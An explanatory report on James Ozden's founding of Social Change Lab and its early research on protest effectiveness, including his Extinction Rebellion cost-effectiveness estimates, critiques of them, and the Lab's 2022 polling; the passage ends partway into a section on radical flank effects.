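# James Ozden and Social Change Lab: the founding and research agenda of a protest research group

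## Why Ozden called for research on protest, up to 2021

Social Change Lab is a UK nonprofit that studies what protest movements achieve and why a few succeed. James Ozden founded it after arguing in 2021 that effective altruists had neglected protest. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to find the ways of doing the most good with given resources. The climate charities it favoured worked through research and lobbying, and few people in the movement had studied street protest.

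Ozden had spent years organising protests. Extinction Rebellion (XR), which launched in Britain in 2018, demanded that the government declare a climate emergency, reach net-zero emissions by 2025 and set up a citizens' assembly to decide how. In April 2019 tens of thousands of its supporters blocked five road junctions in central London for ten days. Most were not seasoned protesters. In the survey behind CUSP's *A New Climate Movement?*, nearly three-quarters of the April participants recalled attending ten demonstrations or fewer in their lives.

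Özden (he spells the name both ways) says on the EA Forum, the community's main discussion site, that he was on XR UK's strategy team and was director and strategy lead of Animal Rebellion, which used XR's methods to campaign against animal farming. He then went through the 2021 incubation programme of Charity Entrepreneurship, an organisation that helps people found charities. By then he was already making EA-style estimates of the effects of activism. In April 2021 he posted an estimate that one volunteer campaign had averted 130,000 animal deaths "in expectation", meaning on average across possible outcomes.

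### The 2021 post

Ozden's *A case for nonviolent protest* (2021) appeared on the Forum that November and was about 20,000 words long. After a reader said the title implied a contrast with violent protest, Ozden changed it to a case for the effectiveness of protest. He sorted his claims by how firmly he held them. He thought three were strong: nonviolent protest is an effective way to influence opinion and policy, public opinion matters a good deal to policy, and effective altruists had given social movements too little thought.

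For the first two, he relied on published research. Bugden's 2020 experiment with 1,421 Americans found that reading about climate protest raised support for the protesters' cause among Democrats and independents and did not lower it among Republicans. Wouters and Walgrave, who studied Belgian politicians, found that protests changed how important the politicians considered an issue and what they intended to do about it. Burstein's review of 52 analyses found a statistically significant effect of public opinion on policy in three-quarters of them. Ozden admitted that there was little research on these questions. Much of the evidence outside the experiments was correlational, and people who know they are in a study may react differently than they would to protest coverage in the evening news.

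Ozden's weaker claims were the ones in which he asked effective altruists to act. They concerned social movement organisations (SMOs), which are named, formal organisations that work to advance a movement's cause, as XR does within the climate movement. He argued that the best protest-based SMOs might outperform the charities EA donors already funded, that donors should give a larger share of their money to young SMOs, and that a movement for change should pursue several routes at once in case one fails. He also gave a "two-person year" research project a 30% chance of finding something more cost-effective than existing options. He thought the project was worth funding even if it found nothing better, since donors would then know to put their money elsewhere.

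Ozden's proposal was narrower than its title suggested. He wanted research on protest, and perhaps early funding for groups less than a year or two old. He did not want EA money to go to XR or Black Lives Matter, which could raise their own money, or £1 million or more to be diverted to social movements.

Ozden had worked for XR and Animal Rebellion for more than two years, and he warned readers to expect "some degree of bias and motivated reasoning". Late in the project he noticed that he had been asking whether he could believe evidence that suited his views, when he should have asked whether he had to. He went back several times and reduced the credit he had given XR.

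### Extinction Rebellion in tonnes per pound

The post centred on an estimate of how much greenhouse gas XR had averted for each pound it spent. Ozden worked on it for about 25 hours.

XR UK spent £503,513 between its launch in July 2018 and May 2019. Ozden ended his count there because he thought XR could by then fund itself through crowdfunding, so that extra donations made little difference. The sum excludes the unpaid time of the volunteers who did most of the work, and the budgets of local groups, which he guessed would add no more than 5 to 10%.

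The largest benefit came from local councils. By Ozden's account no UK council had declared a climate emergency before XR launched, and 300 of 404 had done so by the time he wrote. Many had also set net-zero dates of 2030, twenty years ahead of the national date. He assumed that half of 180 such councils would get there by 2040, which is ten years early, and gave XR 30% of the credit:

Tonnes averted = 30% × 10 years × the yearly emissions of 90 councils

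Dividing this by XR's spending gives 31 tonnes per pound, with a range from 0.23 to 340. The range is wide partly because nobody knows how much a council can cut. Councils directly produce 2 to 5% of the emissions in their areas and strongly influence another third, so they might be able to cut as little as 2% of the local total or as much as 38%. The 30% used for attribution, the share of an outcome credited to one organisation rather than to other causes, is also a judgement, the middle of a range from 10 to 50%. Every calculation in the post needs an attribution figure.

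In April 2021 the government set a national target of cutting emissions 78% from 1990 levels by 2035. Ozden estimated that the previous target, extended in a straight line, would have meant a 74% cut. He also credited XR with 1 to 10% of this four-point difference, which yields 0.1 to 4.3 tonnes per pound.

To estimate Extinction Rebellion's effect on the UK's net-zero law of June 2019, Ozden imagined 100 worlds without the group and assumed that in five of them the UK would reach net zero two years after its 2050 target. This gave an estimate of 0 to 24 tonnes.

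In his last calculation, Ozden estimated how much government climate finance XR had brought about. The government had doubled its international climate finance to £11.6 billion over five years, and he counted £3.87 billion of the increase as more than the earlier trend would have produced. His central guess was that XR was responsible for 1 per cent of that, or £38.7 million, which is 77 times what XR spent. His range was about 8 to 387 times.

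The three carbon results can be compared with Ozden's figures for the Clean Air Task Force (CATF), a policy group that was then the leading EA recommendation on climate. The mean and the ratio are this report's calculations from his numbers.

| Tonnes of CO2 equivalent averted per pound | Pessimistic | Central | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council net-zero dates | 0.23 | 31 | 340 |
| 2035 target | 0.1 | 1.7 | 4.3 |
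| National net-zero date | 0 | 6.0 | 24 |
| Mean of the three | 0.11 | 12.9 | 122.8 |
| CATF | 0.31 | 1.09 | 3.88 |
| Mean divided by CATF | 0.4 | 12 | 32 |

The bottom row matches the comparison in Ozden's summary, which is that XR was 12 times as cost-effective as CATF, with a 90% confidence interval of 0.4 to 32. His other headline figure, 16 tonnes per pound, does not follow from the same table. The central values average 12.9, and dividing 16 by 1.09 would make XR nearly 15 times as cost-effective.

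At 16 tonnes per pound, XR's spending of £503,513 would have averted about 8 million tonnes of emissions, roughly what the UK emitted in a week of 2019. That total is plausible, because a movement that dominated British news for a month may well have brought about a week's worth of cuts that would not otherwise have happened. The figure per pound is startling because XR spent so little.

The 90% interval, 0.4 to 32, compares XR's pessimistic case with CATF's pessimistic case, and optimistic with optimistic, but the two estimates could be wrong in opposite directions. If XR did badly and CATF did well, the ratio is 0.03; if XR did well and CATF did badly, it is almost 400. Those pairings are extreme, but they show that the interval is too narrow. Ozden was only 60% confident in the result.

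### Four calculations or one?

When a reader complained about the guesswork, Ozden replied that he didn't put much weight on any single calculation. He said he had approached the question in four independent ways, all four had given favorable results, and together with the academic studies and his conversations with officials they made a decent case. This is a reasonable argument if the four approaches really are independent.

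The four calculations are only partly independent. Whether councils can cut emissions and whether the UK meets a 2050 deadline are separate uncertainties, so an error about one need not affect the other. But all four calculations use the same cost figure, and the same person chose every attribution share, starting from the belief that the protests of April 2019 had changed the political mood. If that belief overstates the protests' effect, all four results are too high. Ozden makes one link explicit by listing the council declarations among his reasons for crediting XR with some of the climate finance.

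The carbon results also overlap. National emissions come from council areas, so a tonne saved by a council's 2030 pledge may be the same tonne saved by the 2035 target. Adding the three results would count that tonne twice. Averaging them, as the 12-fold figure implies, avoids this but treats estimates for three different policies as estimates of one quantity, and they differ widely. Ozden told the same reader that he trusted the council calculation most and possibly the 2035 one next, but their central values differ by a factor of 18. The council estimate accounts for four-fifths of the average; without it, XR comes out at 3.9 tonnes per pound, three and a half times CATF's figure.

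Social Change Lab later halved the estimate. Its 2022 report *Protest movements: how effective are they?*, which also drew on the Lab's own opinion polls, put XR at 0.1 to 71 tonnes per pound, with a median of 8, or 4 million tonnes at XR's spending. The Lab described this as its most uncertain finding and gave no reason for the change in its summary. It may have cut the council figures by a little under half and left the other two lines unchanged, which would produce both the 8 and the 71, but this is only a guess. A reader of the report quoted the multiple over CATF as 7, with a range of 0.2 to 18, which fits the revised tonnages (8 divided by 1.09 is 7.3). The same reader still gave the tonnage as 16, the earlier estimate.

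### Objections and replies

Most of the criticism came in the comments under the post, and Ozden answered a good deal of it.

The reader who complained about guesswork pointed out that a small change in XR's assumed share greatly changes the estimate. The same reader doubted that a pledge made two years sooner brings net zero two years sooner, and thought it might make no difference. Ozden accepted the second point and called his net-zero calculation one of the weaker ones. He replied to the first that the numbers could not justify spending tens of millions on protest, but that they had narrowed his own uncertainty. Before calculating them, he would have believed anything from XR being harmful to XR being about as good as CATF. He had also tried to constrain his guesses with a checklist from Founders Pledge, a group that advises donors. It covered how crowded the field was, what role each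 group played, whether the timing fit, whether the group led or followed, and whether the government would have acted anyway. Two civil servants told him that XR had raised the ambition of climate policy. In one anecdote, the business department had commissioned an internal study of how hard net zero by 2025 would be when XR was the group demanding it. Neither official had worked directly on the policies in the estimate, so their accounts are evidence that XR had some influence but are little help in deciding whether the right share is 1% or 30%.

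Another worry was that XR had benefited from a rise in climate concern that it did not cause. Greta Thunberg began her school strike in August 2018, the UN's climate panel issued its warning about 1.5°C of warming that autumn, and David Attenborough's climate documentaries followed in 2019. Ozden answered that XR's first actions drew 1,000 and then 5,000 people in October and November 2018, before the mass school strikes, and that XR gave adults something to join when the strikes were for teenagers. The Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) cites polling from before and just after the April 2019 protests, in which the share of Britons naming the environment among the country's top three issues rose from 17% to 29%. The Fund pays for climate protest and, according to Ozden, owes its existence to XR's success, so it has an interest in crediting the protests. The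 polling also can't be used to separate XR's effect from that of everything else that happened that spring. Ozden's argument is stronger for the emergency declarations, which were XR's own demand, than for the 2035 target, which the government announced two years later as it prepared to host a UN climate summit.

Ozden had written that XR's "huge popularity" helped to influence councils. A reader pointed to a YouGov list on which XR was the second most disliked charity in Britain, after the far-right English Defence League, with 38% disliking it. Ozden conceded that "popularity" was the wrong word but stood by his argument, explaining that he had meant XR was famous and had hundreds of local groups pressing councils. He added that people inside XR thought it didn't matter whether the public liked them, as long as support for climate action grew. The reader agreed that the polling on environmental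 concern was good evidence that it had grown.

He had a weaker answer to the concern about EA's reputation. The same reader thought that endorsing XR at its height could have damaged that reputation, because of XR's disruption and its loose use of evidence. Ozden agreed, and said he had always assumed that any support would stay behind the scenes. Another commenter replied that secret funding, once discovered, would do more harm than open funding and would feed conspiracy theories. That seems right, and it means an EA donor must either support disruptive groups publicly or not support them at all.

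The comparison with CATF drew a more technical objection. XR's figure is an average over everything it spent, but a donor choosing a charity needs the marginal return, the good that the next pound would do. Increasing a volunteer-run movement's budget by a tenth will not make the movement a tenth larger. Ozden partly answered this in the post, where he said that XR had stopped being a good buy by mid-2019 and that he was arguing for funding groups when they start. For a group that would not exist without its first grant, the average return over its early life is closer to the marginal return.

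CATF's side of the comparison is also shaky. In 2021, Stein and Huynh, of the climate charity evaluator Giving Green, modelled how much American climate activism raised the odds of Congress passing a climate bill. In their realistic case, activism adds five percentage points to the chance of an ambitious Democratic bill that would cut emissions by 3,200 million tonnes, and one point to the chance of a modest bipartisan bill. Using the income of the Sunrise Movement, a youth climate group, as the cost, they estimated $0.15 per tonne, or 6.7 tonnes per dollar. In their worst case, which they thought very unlikely, activism wrecks bipartisan bills and adds a tonne of emissions for every $1.04 spent. Ozden's carbon ranges leave out this possibility because they stop at zero.

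Stein and Huynh's raw result is close to Ozden's, but their ratio of activism to CATF is much lower. They took CATF's cost from Founders Pledge as $0.29 per tonne, which makes activism about twice as good. At the exchange rate of the time, that is between four and five tonnes per pound, roughly four times the figure Ozden used. With that number in his table, XR's advantage drops from 12-fold to a little under threefold, and with the Lab's revised median it drops below twofold. The two studies also do little to confirm each other, because Stein and Huynh's result depends on the five points, which they call highly subjective. If half a point is used instead, the cost of activism rises to $1.23 per tonne.

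### Picking the next one

The most important objection to Ozden's proposal was that he had chosen a group, Extinction Rebellion (XR), that was already famous when he measured it. A donor in 2018 would have had to pick it out from all the groups that failed. Ozden answered by appealing to hits-based giving, which means funding many projects that will probably fail because a few may succeed on a very large scale. He assumed that other outstanding social movement organizations would come within a factor of ten of XR.

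When a reader pressed him on the odds, Ozden put the chance of a new group reaching XR's scale at 0.1 to 1%. He also thought a launch would cost less than £100,000. At £100,000 each, a thousand launches would cost £100 million and produce between one and ten XRs. Using the 12.9 tonnes per pound from his table, that is 6.5 to 65 million tonnes, or 0.07 to 0.65 tonnes for each pound of seed money, against 1.09 for CATF. He also gave a new group about a 10% chance of matching Animal Rebellion, which he rated 1 to 10% as successful as XR. Counting these smaller successes raises the range to between 0.13 and 1.3 tonnes per pound. So a donor who funded new protest groups at random would probably do worse than one who gave to CATF, even if the donor took credit for everything that later supporters paid for.

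The case for funding protest thus depended on whether anyone could identify promising groups in advance, and in 2021 Ozden did not claim to know how. His questions for further research included how often groups succeed, what the early signs of success are, and how much success depends on a group's own choices compared with lucky timing. He already had five months of funding from the EA Infrastructure Fund to start work in January.

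## Founding, theory of change and first funding, 2021 to 2022

Ozden took the Charity Entrepreneurship course partly to find out whether he still wanted to be a full-time activist. Police had arrested him 11 times, his court costs were adding up, and Animal Rebellion had never had a breakthrough like XR's. He later described this period in *James on Changed My Mind, talking about disruptive protests and social movements*, an episode of the podcast How I Learned to Love Shrimp. He told colleagues at Animal Rebellion that he might or might not come back after the two-month course. During the course, he still helped with a 72-hour blockade of a McDonald's burger factory in Scunthorpe and joined calls with the other participants after barely sleeping.

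The Lab was incorporated on 22 December 2021, according to *Company Overview for SOCIAL CHANGE LAB LTD (13814623)* from Companies House, the official register of British companies. InfluenceWatch's *Social Change Lab*, a profile by a conservative watchdog, cites Ozden's LinkedIn page in dating the Lab to November 2021, the month he published his case for protest. The Lab's two-person team did not begin work until 2022.

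Social Change Lab is a private company limited by guarantee, a common form for British nonprofits. It has no shareholders, and its members promise a fixed sum towards its debts if it closes. Ozden was the only director until August 2023, according to Companies House's *People for SOCIAL CHANGE LAB LTD (13814623)*. The Lab had outside advisers, but Ozden, who had warned readers about his own bias, had no fellow directors while it was choosing its first questions and methods.

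The EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF), which pays for projects that build up or inform the effective altruism community, named Ozden as the recipient of its grant. *September-December 2021*, the fund's grant report by Daniel, Hutchinson and colleagues, lists $63,117 for two full-time researchers for five months. This included $29,167 for the second researcher, which the fund would pay only if it was satisfied with the person Ozden proposed. The fund approved 78.5% of applications in that round, so the grant shows little more than that it thought the project worth trying.

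Ozden advertised the post with a salary of £30,000 to £45,000 a year, pro rata, and an application deadline of 7 January 2022. Social Change Lab's *Junior or senior research role in the field of social movement research* described the first project as a study of whether nonviolent protests are cost-effective compared with direct charity work or policy advocacy. Ozden hired Sam Glover, who had recently finished a master's degree in democracy and comparative politics at University College London. For his thesis, Glover had applied machine learning to Twitter data to study how legislators respond to Eurosceptic pressure in their constituencies. Neither man was an academic, and they told readers that they would take longer than a specialist to sort good papers from bad.

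### From protest to policy

In March 2022 the pair introduced the Lab on the EA Forum in a post titled *Initial research on social movements & protest* (JamesÖz and Glover, 2022; JamesÖz is Ozden's username). The post depends on two theories of change, which are the steps by which an activity is supposed to produce its intended result. One runs from a protest to a better law or company policy, and the other from the Lab's research to better decisions by donors and activists.

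The Lab thought protest could work through public discourse, public opinion, voting, policymakers and companies. The table shows the Lab's confidence rating for each route. The middle column is an interpretation of what each route needs in order to help a cause.

| Protest changes | What has to be true | Confidence in March 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Public discourse | News coverage deals with the issue as well as the protesters | Medium |
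| Public opinion | The protest wins over more people than it puts off | Medium |
| Voting | People who change their minds also vote on the issue | Medium |
| Policymakers' beliefs | Politicians take the protest as a sign of what voters want | Low, little evidence |
| Policy | Those beliefs survive party discipline, budgets and lobbying | Low, mixed evidence |
| Companies | Giving in costs a firm less than holding out | No rating |

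The Lab also had low confidence in lasting effects on opinion and discourse. Studies that can separate cause from coincidence nearly always cover a short period, so few researchers had looked for effects years later.

The Lab was therefore less confident about the step from protest to policy. All the benefits in Ozden's estimate for XR came from government decisions, and in 2021 he had counted protest's influence on policy among his strong claims. He may not have changed his mind, since "strong" had meant that he held a view firmly and "low" now meant that few studies supported it. Still, a donor who had read only the 2021 post would have overestimated the evidence on policy. The March post was also inconsistent. In the text, the Lab described moderate evidence for effects on legislators and companies, but in the table it gave policymakers' beliefs a low rating and left companies out.

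A low rating meant that no more than two studies supported a claim, or that results were mixed. Medium meant three to six studies, and strong meant seven or more. Social Change Lab called these cut-offs "somewhat arbitrary". They also make it easier for vague claims to get a high rating. The Lab gave its top rating to the claims that protest can have significant short-term impacts and that it can be effective in North America and Western Europe. A study of almost any outcome could count towards either of these, while only a study of elections could count towards the claim about voting.

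When the Lab published its full report that summer, a commenter objected to how it counted studies. If researchers ran 1,000 studies of a useless intervention, about 50 would produce a significant result by chance, and that would count as strong evidence on the Lab's scale. Ozden replied that the Lab had explained itself badly and had looked at the share of studies supporting a claim, including any that went against it. On voting, it had found five sound studies. Four showed significant positive effects, and the fifth found an effect in some settings and almost none in others. This reply addresses the 1,000-study example but not the protests that changed nothing and that nobody wrote up, and Ozden conceded that there was some publication bias.

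The ratings came from two literature reviews covering more than 60 studies. Ozden and Glover found studies through keyword searches, followed up the authors they found, and asked five academics which papers mattered most. The search was not systematic. They left out the political scientist Erica Chenoweth's research on campaigns to topple governments because they were interested in protest with other aims. XR had based a slogan on that research, saying that no movement had failed after mobilising 3.5% of the population. Ozden says he and the people around him had held on to that claim.

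### From research to decisions

The Lab expected to help philanthropists compare protest groups with the charities they already funded, and to help movements use social science to choose better tactics.

The philanthropic route could justify the grant even if donors redirected little money. If the research led a donor to switch from one charity to a protest group that does twice as much good per dollar, each dollar switched would add as much good as another dollar given to the original charity. The EAIF's $63,117 would therefore break even once donors had switched $63,117. In 2021 Ozden had estimated a 30% chance of finding something better, which raises the amount donors would have to switch after a success to about $210,000. However, his estimate was for two person-years of work, and the grant paid for ten months.

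The calculation assumes that the research can tell which option is better, that donors will believe it, and that there are groups able to use the money well. Social Change Lab doubted the first assumption and thought conclusive evidence "highly unlikely" by July. Researchers can rarely run a randomised trial of a protest movement, and the effects may take years and come indirectly through the media. The lab aimed instead to reduce the uncertainty enough to show whether protest deserved more time or money.

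In *How effective are protests?*, a blog post from that spring, Ozden again argued for hits-based giving, this time comparing it to venture capital. But he was not sure that any climate or animal group then combined high expected impact with a clear need for money, and he hesitated to recommend one. He preferred donors to pay for training, incubators and research into strategy. The Lab's early advice to donors was therefore mostly to fund work that helps movements in general, including research like its own. Dan Stein of Giving Green, who broadly favoured funding protest, replied to the March post that his organisation had also struggled to find American climate groups to recommend.

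The route through movements had a different weakness. The Lab suspected that political conditions sometimes matter more than anything a movement does. It found strong evidence that nonviolence works better than violence, and moderate evidence that protests do better when they are large, have a unified message and draw a visibly diverse crowd. But if political conditions usually matter more, advice on when to protest would help movements more than advice on how to protest.

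Activists also had to be willing to listen to unfavourable findings. Ozden later said on the podcast How I Learned to Love Shrimp that groups thanked him for favourable results and wanted to send them to their funders, but that some responded to unfavourable ones by saying the study was wrong or had measured the wrong thing. He came to wonder what the research was for if groups would not change tactics. This is his own recollection of "some activist groups", but as a former organiser he was probably as well placed as anyone to get them to listen.

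### Climate and animals first

Social Change Lab started with climate change and animal advocacy because both already had active movements, from which it thought it could learn most. It took the existing groups as a sign that conditions for protest were at least somewhat favourable, but did not claim that these causes suited protest best. Ozden had also organised in both movements, which must have made the choice easier.

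It described pandemic prevention, immigration reform and existential risks as more speculative. Existential risks are those that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. In early 2022 there was hardly any protest movement about them to poll or interview, so any lessons would have had to come from other causes. Animal advocacy had a milder form of this problem, because the strong evidence the Lab had found concerned civil rights, climate change and social welfare.

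Grantmakers and other effective altruists kept asking the Lab how well findings about climate protest applied to protest for animals, or to protest in a country with a different political system. They also asked how far a few experiments could be trusted when the participants had only read made-up news stories about protests.

They also asked about backfire, which occurs when protest reduces support for its own cause. Published experiments had conflicting results. *The Activist's Dilemma*, a study that Glover had discussed in an article for animal advocates, found that extreme actions such as breaking into an animal-testing facility reduced support for the movement's goals, whereas Bugden's experiment on climate protest found no such effect. The Lab wanted to know how to prevent backfire and how it might affect the reputations of the protest's funders. It planned to poll the British public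 before and after forthcoming climate protests, with help from academics and the polling company YouGov.

Johannes Ackva, commenting on one of Ozden's articles, pointed out that a movement group that receives less money than other organisations is underfunded only if lack of money is holding it back. Ozden accepted the distinction but argued that lack of money did hold some groups back. XR had at one point run out of money and lost 200 paid volunteers, and good organisers often left because they could not live on what they earned. The Lab intended to ask movement leaders what they would do with more money.

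The last of the main questions was whether anyone could predict which movements would succeed. Ozden told Stein that this question was among the hardest to answer and was the reason for the Lab's review of success factors. A list of these factors is only a start, because one of them, size, can't be seen until a movement has grown.

### Asking funders what would persuade them

Before settling on its methods, the Lab interviewed grantmakers at eight EA institutions, including Open Philanthropy, Founders Pledge and EA Funds. The grantmakers worked on animal welfare, climate change and building the EA movement. The interviews lasted 30 to 60 minutes. Most questions were open-ended because the Lab wanted to know what the grantmakers already believed about protest.

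They disagreed about what evidence they wanted, which Social Change Lab admitted "doesn't make our life easy". One favoured natural experiments, in which chance exposes one group of people to a protest but not another. Two wanted opinion polls, and two opposed research using Twitter. Those who funded animal work were keener on case studies than the rest, because academics had written so little about animal protest.

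The Lab also ran an informal survey in which 49 effective altruists scored the possible methods from 1 to 5. Their priorities differed somewhat from the grantmakers', but both groups liked the idea of interviewing policymakers, which the Lab later did. The survey otherwise had very little influence on the Lab's plans, and the Lab added more methods afterwards.

The interviews were a sensible precaution for a group that hoped to change where money went, but they covered only part of its audience. EA Funds runs the EAIF, so the Lab was consulting the organisation that was already funding it. The Lab also spoke to two funders outside the eight institutions, one in animal welfare and one who paid for a significant proportion of existing climate protest, but left their answers out of its published tables. Of everyone in the sample, the climate funder had the most experience of the decision the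 Lab wanted to inform. The Lab had not yet asked the movements what held them back, but listed this as a next step.

### Whether to continue

The grant would last until about the end of June 2022. The Lab said it would evaluate its own impact more thoroughly towards the end of the project, and would seek more money if it and others found the work useful. If the work turned out less helpful than hoped, it said, "we don't plan on continuing". But the Lab didn't specify what result would count as failure, so the decision was left to the Lab and its funders. The Lab had estimated XR's cost-effectiveness but had no similar estimate for itself, and Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, lists the Lab without one.

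The Lab published its full report on protest outcomes that summer. SoGive's *SoGive Grants: a promising pilot* lists £18,400 to pay two full-time staff for two months. A second EAIF grant, of $32,692, is recorded for October 2022. It was roughly half the size of the first, and the two total $95,809.

By then the Lab was recruiting again, for a six-month post that it would extend only if it found the money. In its advert, *Researcher / Research Manager*, which had a deadline of 2 October, the Lab asked why social movements fail, what outside conditions help them grow, and how often a social movement organisation achieves a large success. Ozden's case for funding new groups had depended on that last figure a year earlier.

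## What the Lab found about disruption and public opinion, 2022 to 2024

The Lab published its report on protest outcomes in the summer of 2022, after six months of work. The team combined its literature review with an opinion poll, interviews with academics and policymakers, and the revised estimate for XR. They looked mainly at North America and Western Europe, and mostly at movements with at least 1,000 active participants. The Lab wanted to know what protest can achieve, and it thought most protest movements achieve little.

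In natural experiments on four movements, protest shifted votes by about 1 to 6 percentage points. Public opinion shifted by 2 to 10%. Social Change Lab's *Protest Outcomes Literature Review* also reports that some experiments found no effect, and that very few researchers had studied protest in the Global South. The evidence on policy was still thin. Most of the studies found a positive effect, but Ozden was only 40 to 60% confident in the Lab's answer. Some of the policymakers the Lab interviewed thought most movements had little impact, though they could name a few that had changed British policy on climate or animal welfare.

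### Nonviolence, numbers and luck

In a companion report on why some movements succeed, Social Change Lab identified three factors that seemed to have large effects and good evidence behind them: nonviolent tactics, large numbers and a favourable political context.

Nonviolence had the most research behind it. Wasow's study of the 1960s civil rights movement found that places with nonviolent protests moved towards the Democrats and places with violent ones towards the Republicans. The effect of size is harder to judge, because people may join a protest when they already expect it to win. Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher decides how big the crowd is. In Wouters and Walgrave's experiment, Belgian politicians were more willing to act after seeing news of a larger protest. One of the Lab's interviewees warned that small protests against austerity in southern Europe had had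 "pretty much zero effect".

Context covers public opinion before the protest, allies in power, the media and luck. One expert guessed that how elites receive a protest might explain 80% of the variation in outcomes. The Lab had not reviewed this literature extensively, so its high rating for context is less secure than the other two. The Lab also warned that the whole exercise favoured factors that are easy to measure.

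This advice did not settle the argument about XR's methods, because blocking a road is nonviolent but many people hate it. A movement needs to know whether disruptive protest backfires. Public dislike of the protesters does not count as backfire if support for the cause holds up.

### The April 2022 poll

Just Stop Oil, a new group demanding an end to new oil and gas projects, began blockading refineries and oil depots on 1 April 2022. XR also protested that month. Social Change Lab commissioned YouGov to survey about 2,000 people on each of 29 March, 9 April and 19 April. Each survey sampled different people, except for about 130 repeat respondents in the last one, so the Lab could compare averages but not track changes in individuals' views.

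By the last survey, 63% of respondents said they knew about the protests. Only 18% supported them and 56% opposed them. Opinion on the climate hardly changed between the first survey and the last. The table gives the change in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers differ.

| What the survey measured | Change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take climate action | +0.07 | 0.01 to 0.14 |
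| Support for Just Stop Oil's goals | +0.04 | −0.03 to 0.10 |
| Awareness of fossil fuels' impact | +0.02 | −0.04 to 0.08 |
| Concern about climate change | −0.01 | −0.07 to 0.06 |
| Agreement with arguments for more UK oil and gas | −0.01 | −0.07 to 0.05 |

The Lab reported that there had been "no loss of support for climate policies". The poll is evidence against a strong backfire, but it cannot establish that there was no loss, because a result that is not significant is compatible with every value in its confidence interval. Concern about climate change could have fallen by 0.07 standard deviations, as much as the rise in willingness to act that the Lab presented as its main positive finding.

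Other events could also have hidden a small backlash. The UN's climate panel published a report on 4 April, and the government published an energy strategy two days later. If the UN report raised concern while the protests lowered it, the surveys would show little change. A commenter wondered whether a few days was too soon for a backlash to appear. Ozden thought at least some sign of it would have appeared at the height of the disruption, but he agreed that the surveys would have missed anything that came weeks later.

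The evidence that willingness to act rose is also weak. The p-value was 0.02, which the Lab adjusted to 0.09 because it had tested several measures. If there were no real effect on any of five independent measures, there would still be about a 10% chance that at least one would give a p-value of 0.02 or lower. People said they were more likely to talk about the environment, contact their MP or attend a legal march. They were not significantly more likely to donate, volunteer or take part in civil disobedience.

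The share willing to take part in some form of climate activism rose from 8.7% to 11.3%, which the Lab reported as 1.7 million additional people. A rise of 2.6 percentage points equals 1.7 million people only in a population of about 65 million, which is close to the whole UK population, including children. The UK had roughly 53 million adults, so the figure should be about 1.4 million. Sampling error alone means the rise could be between 0.8 and 4.4 points, or 0.4 to 2.3 million adults.

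XR's protests of April 2019 seem to have moved opinion more. The Climate Emergency Fund cites a poll by Kenward and Brick that found a significant increase in concern after the protests. Kenward also helped the Lab design its own survey. The Lab suggested that the war in Ukraine had displaced news coverage of Just Stop Oil, and that concern was already too high to rise much. Ozden therefore told a reader that protest to raise general awareness of climate change was now less useful in Britain than three or four years earlier, and that groups with specific policy targets looked more promising.

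### Jacob's objections

Jacob, a commenter on the EA Forum, spent about three hours on the outcomes report and was not persuaded. The first of Jacob's four objections was about the report's counting of supportive studies. Ozden said the problem was poor communication, but Jacob asked whether that was the only problem, since the report had set its thresholds in numbers of studies. Ozden answered that the Lab had looked for every relevant paper and had not excluded any for finding no effect.

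He also calculated that if protest had no effect on voting, the chance that all five of the Lab's voting studies would find an effect was 0.05 to the fifth power, or 0.0003%. The correct figure is 0.00003%, so the slip weakened his case, but his assumptions are a larger problem. Because the fifth study's result was mixed, it is fairer to use the chance that at least four of the five would find an effect, which is 0.003%, a hundred times higher. The formula also assumes that the five studies are independent and that no others went unpublished. If journals published only significant results, all five published studies would show an effect even if protest had none.

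The better way to settle this is to look at the quality of the studies. *Do protests work?*, a later review by Dickens, did so by accepting only natural experiments. Most of these compare places where it rained on the day of a protest with places where it stayed dry, because unexpected rain keeps people away from a protest but should not otherwise affect how they vote.

Few of the Lab's five voting studies pass this test. One concerned Ku Klux Klan activity and another European elections, and both were observational, so they cannot show whether protest changed opinion or opinion produced the protest. Wasow used rain to estimate the effect of violent protests only, and found that they reduced the Democratic vote. In a study of Black Lives Matter, rain during six of nine comparison periods outside the main protests also predicted the 2020 vote, which suggests that something other than protest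 linked rain to the vote. That leaves the study of the conservative Tea Party protests of 2009. Rain on the day of the protests lowered the Republican vote share by about 1.6 points, and rain on almost all of 627 other dates had a smaller effect.

Dickens added newer studies of the 2017 Women's March and the first Earth Day, and the pooled effect on support was again about 1.6 points. When he added three hypothetical studies that found no effect, to allow for missing research, the average halved and was barely significant. He still thought it 90% likely that protest works in certain contexts. He judged the Lab's confidence ratings defensible, but thought it had inferred causation too readily from weak studies. Dickens had donated to a group that organises protests and said he would prefer to find that they work. All the natural experiments cover big nationwide protests in the United States.

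Jacob's second objection was that social desirability bias could have distorted the April poll, since people tend to give pollsters answers that sound good. Ozden replied that the bias should be about the same in all three surveys and so would not affect the change between them. Jacob pointed out that a wave of protest might itself make concern for the climate seem more respectable, raising the bias in the later surveys and perhaps hiding a backlash. Ozden found this hard to believe because only 18% of the public supported the protests. But someone can dislike people who block oil depots and still want to sound green, so Jacob had the stronger argument. Nobody knows how large the bias was, or even its direction. Ozden had already given the poll the lowest of the report's three weightings.

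The other two objections were partly misunderstandings. Jacob thought the Lab's focus on "unusually influential" movements meant it might have picked studies by their results, which would guarantee a favourable answer. Ozden explained that academics rarely study small protests, so the Lab had only large ones to review. Jacob accepted this, but a donor deciding whether to fund a small new group still learns little from research on large protests.

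The last complaint was about how the Lab expressed confidence. The Lab had sorted effects into five sizes and scored its confidence in each answer from 0 to 100%, labelling the bottom of the scale "highly uncertain". Jacob observed that someone who knew nothing would have 20% confidence in each of the five options, and that 1% confidence in a large effect means near certainty that the effect is not large. Ozden said that the score was the probability that the Lab had chosen the right size, and that other readers had understood it.

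Jacob eventually edited the original comment to say that three of the four points came from miscommunication and that parts of the work deserved somewhat more credence. Jacob still disagreed about the poll and thought the conclusions "overconfident given the methods". Ozden thought the report justified a "minor-moderate" change of view, but did not expect it to turn a sceptic into an enthusiast. He offered to pay Jacob or another reviewer for a fuller critique.

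### The M25 and Friends of the Earth

Disruptive groups sometimes argue that they help a cause even when the public dislikes them, because they make moderate campaigners look reasonable. Sociologists call this a positive radical flank effect, in which a movement's radical groups increase support for its moderate ones. The effect is negative when they reduce that support.

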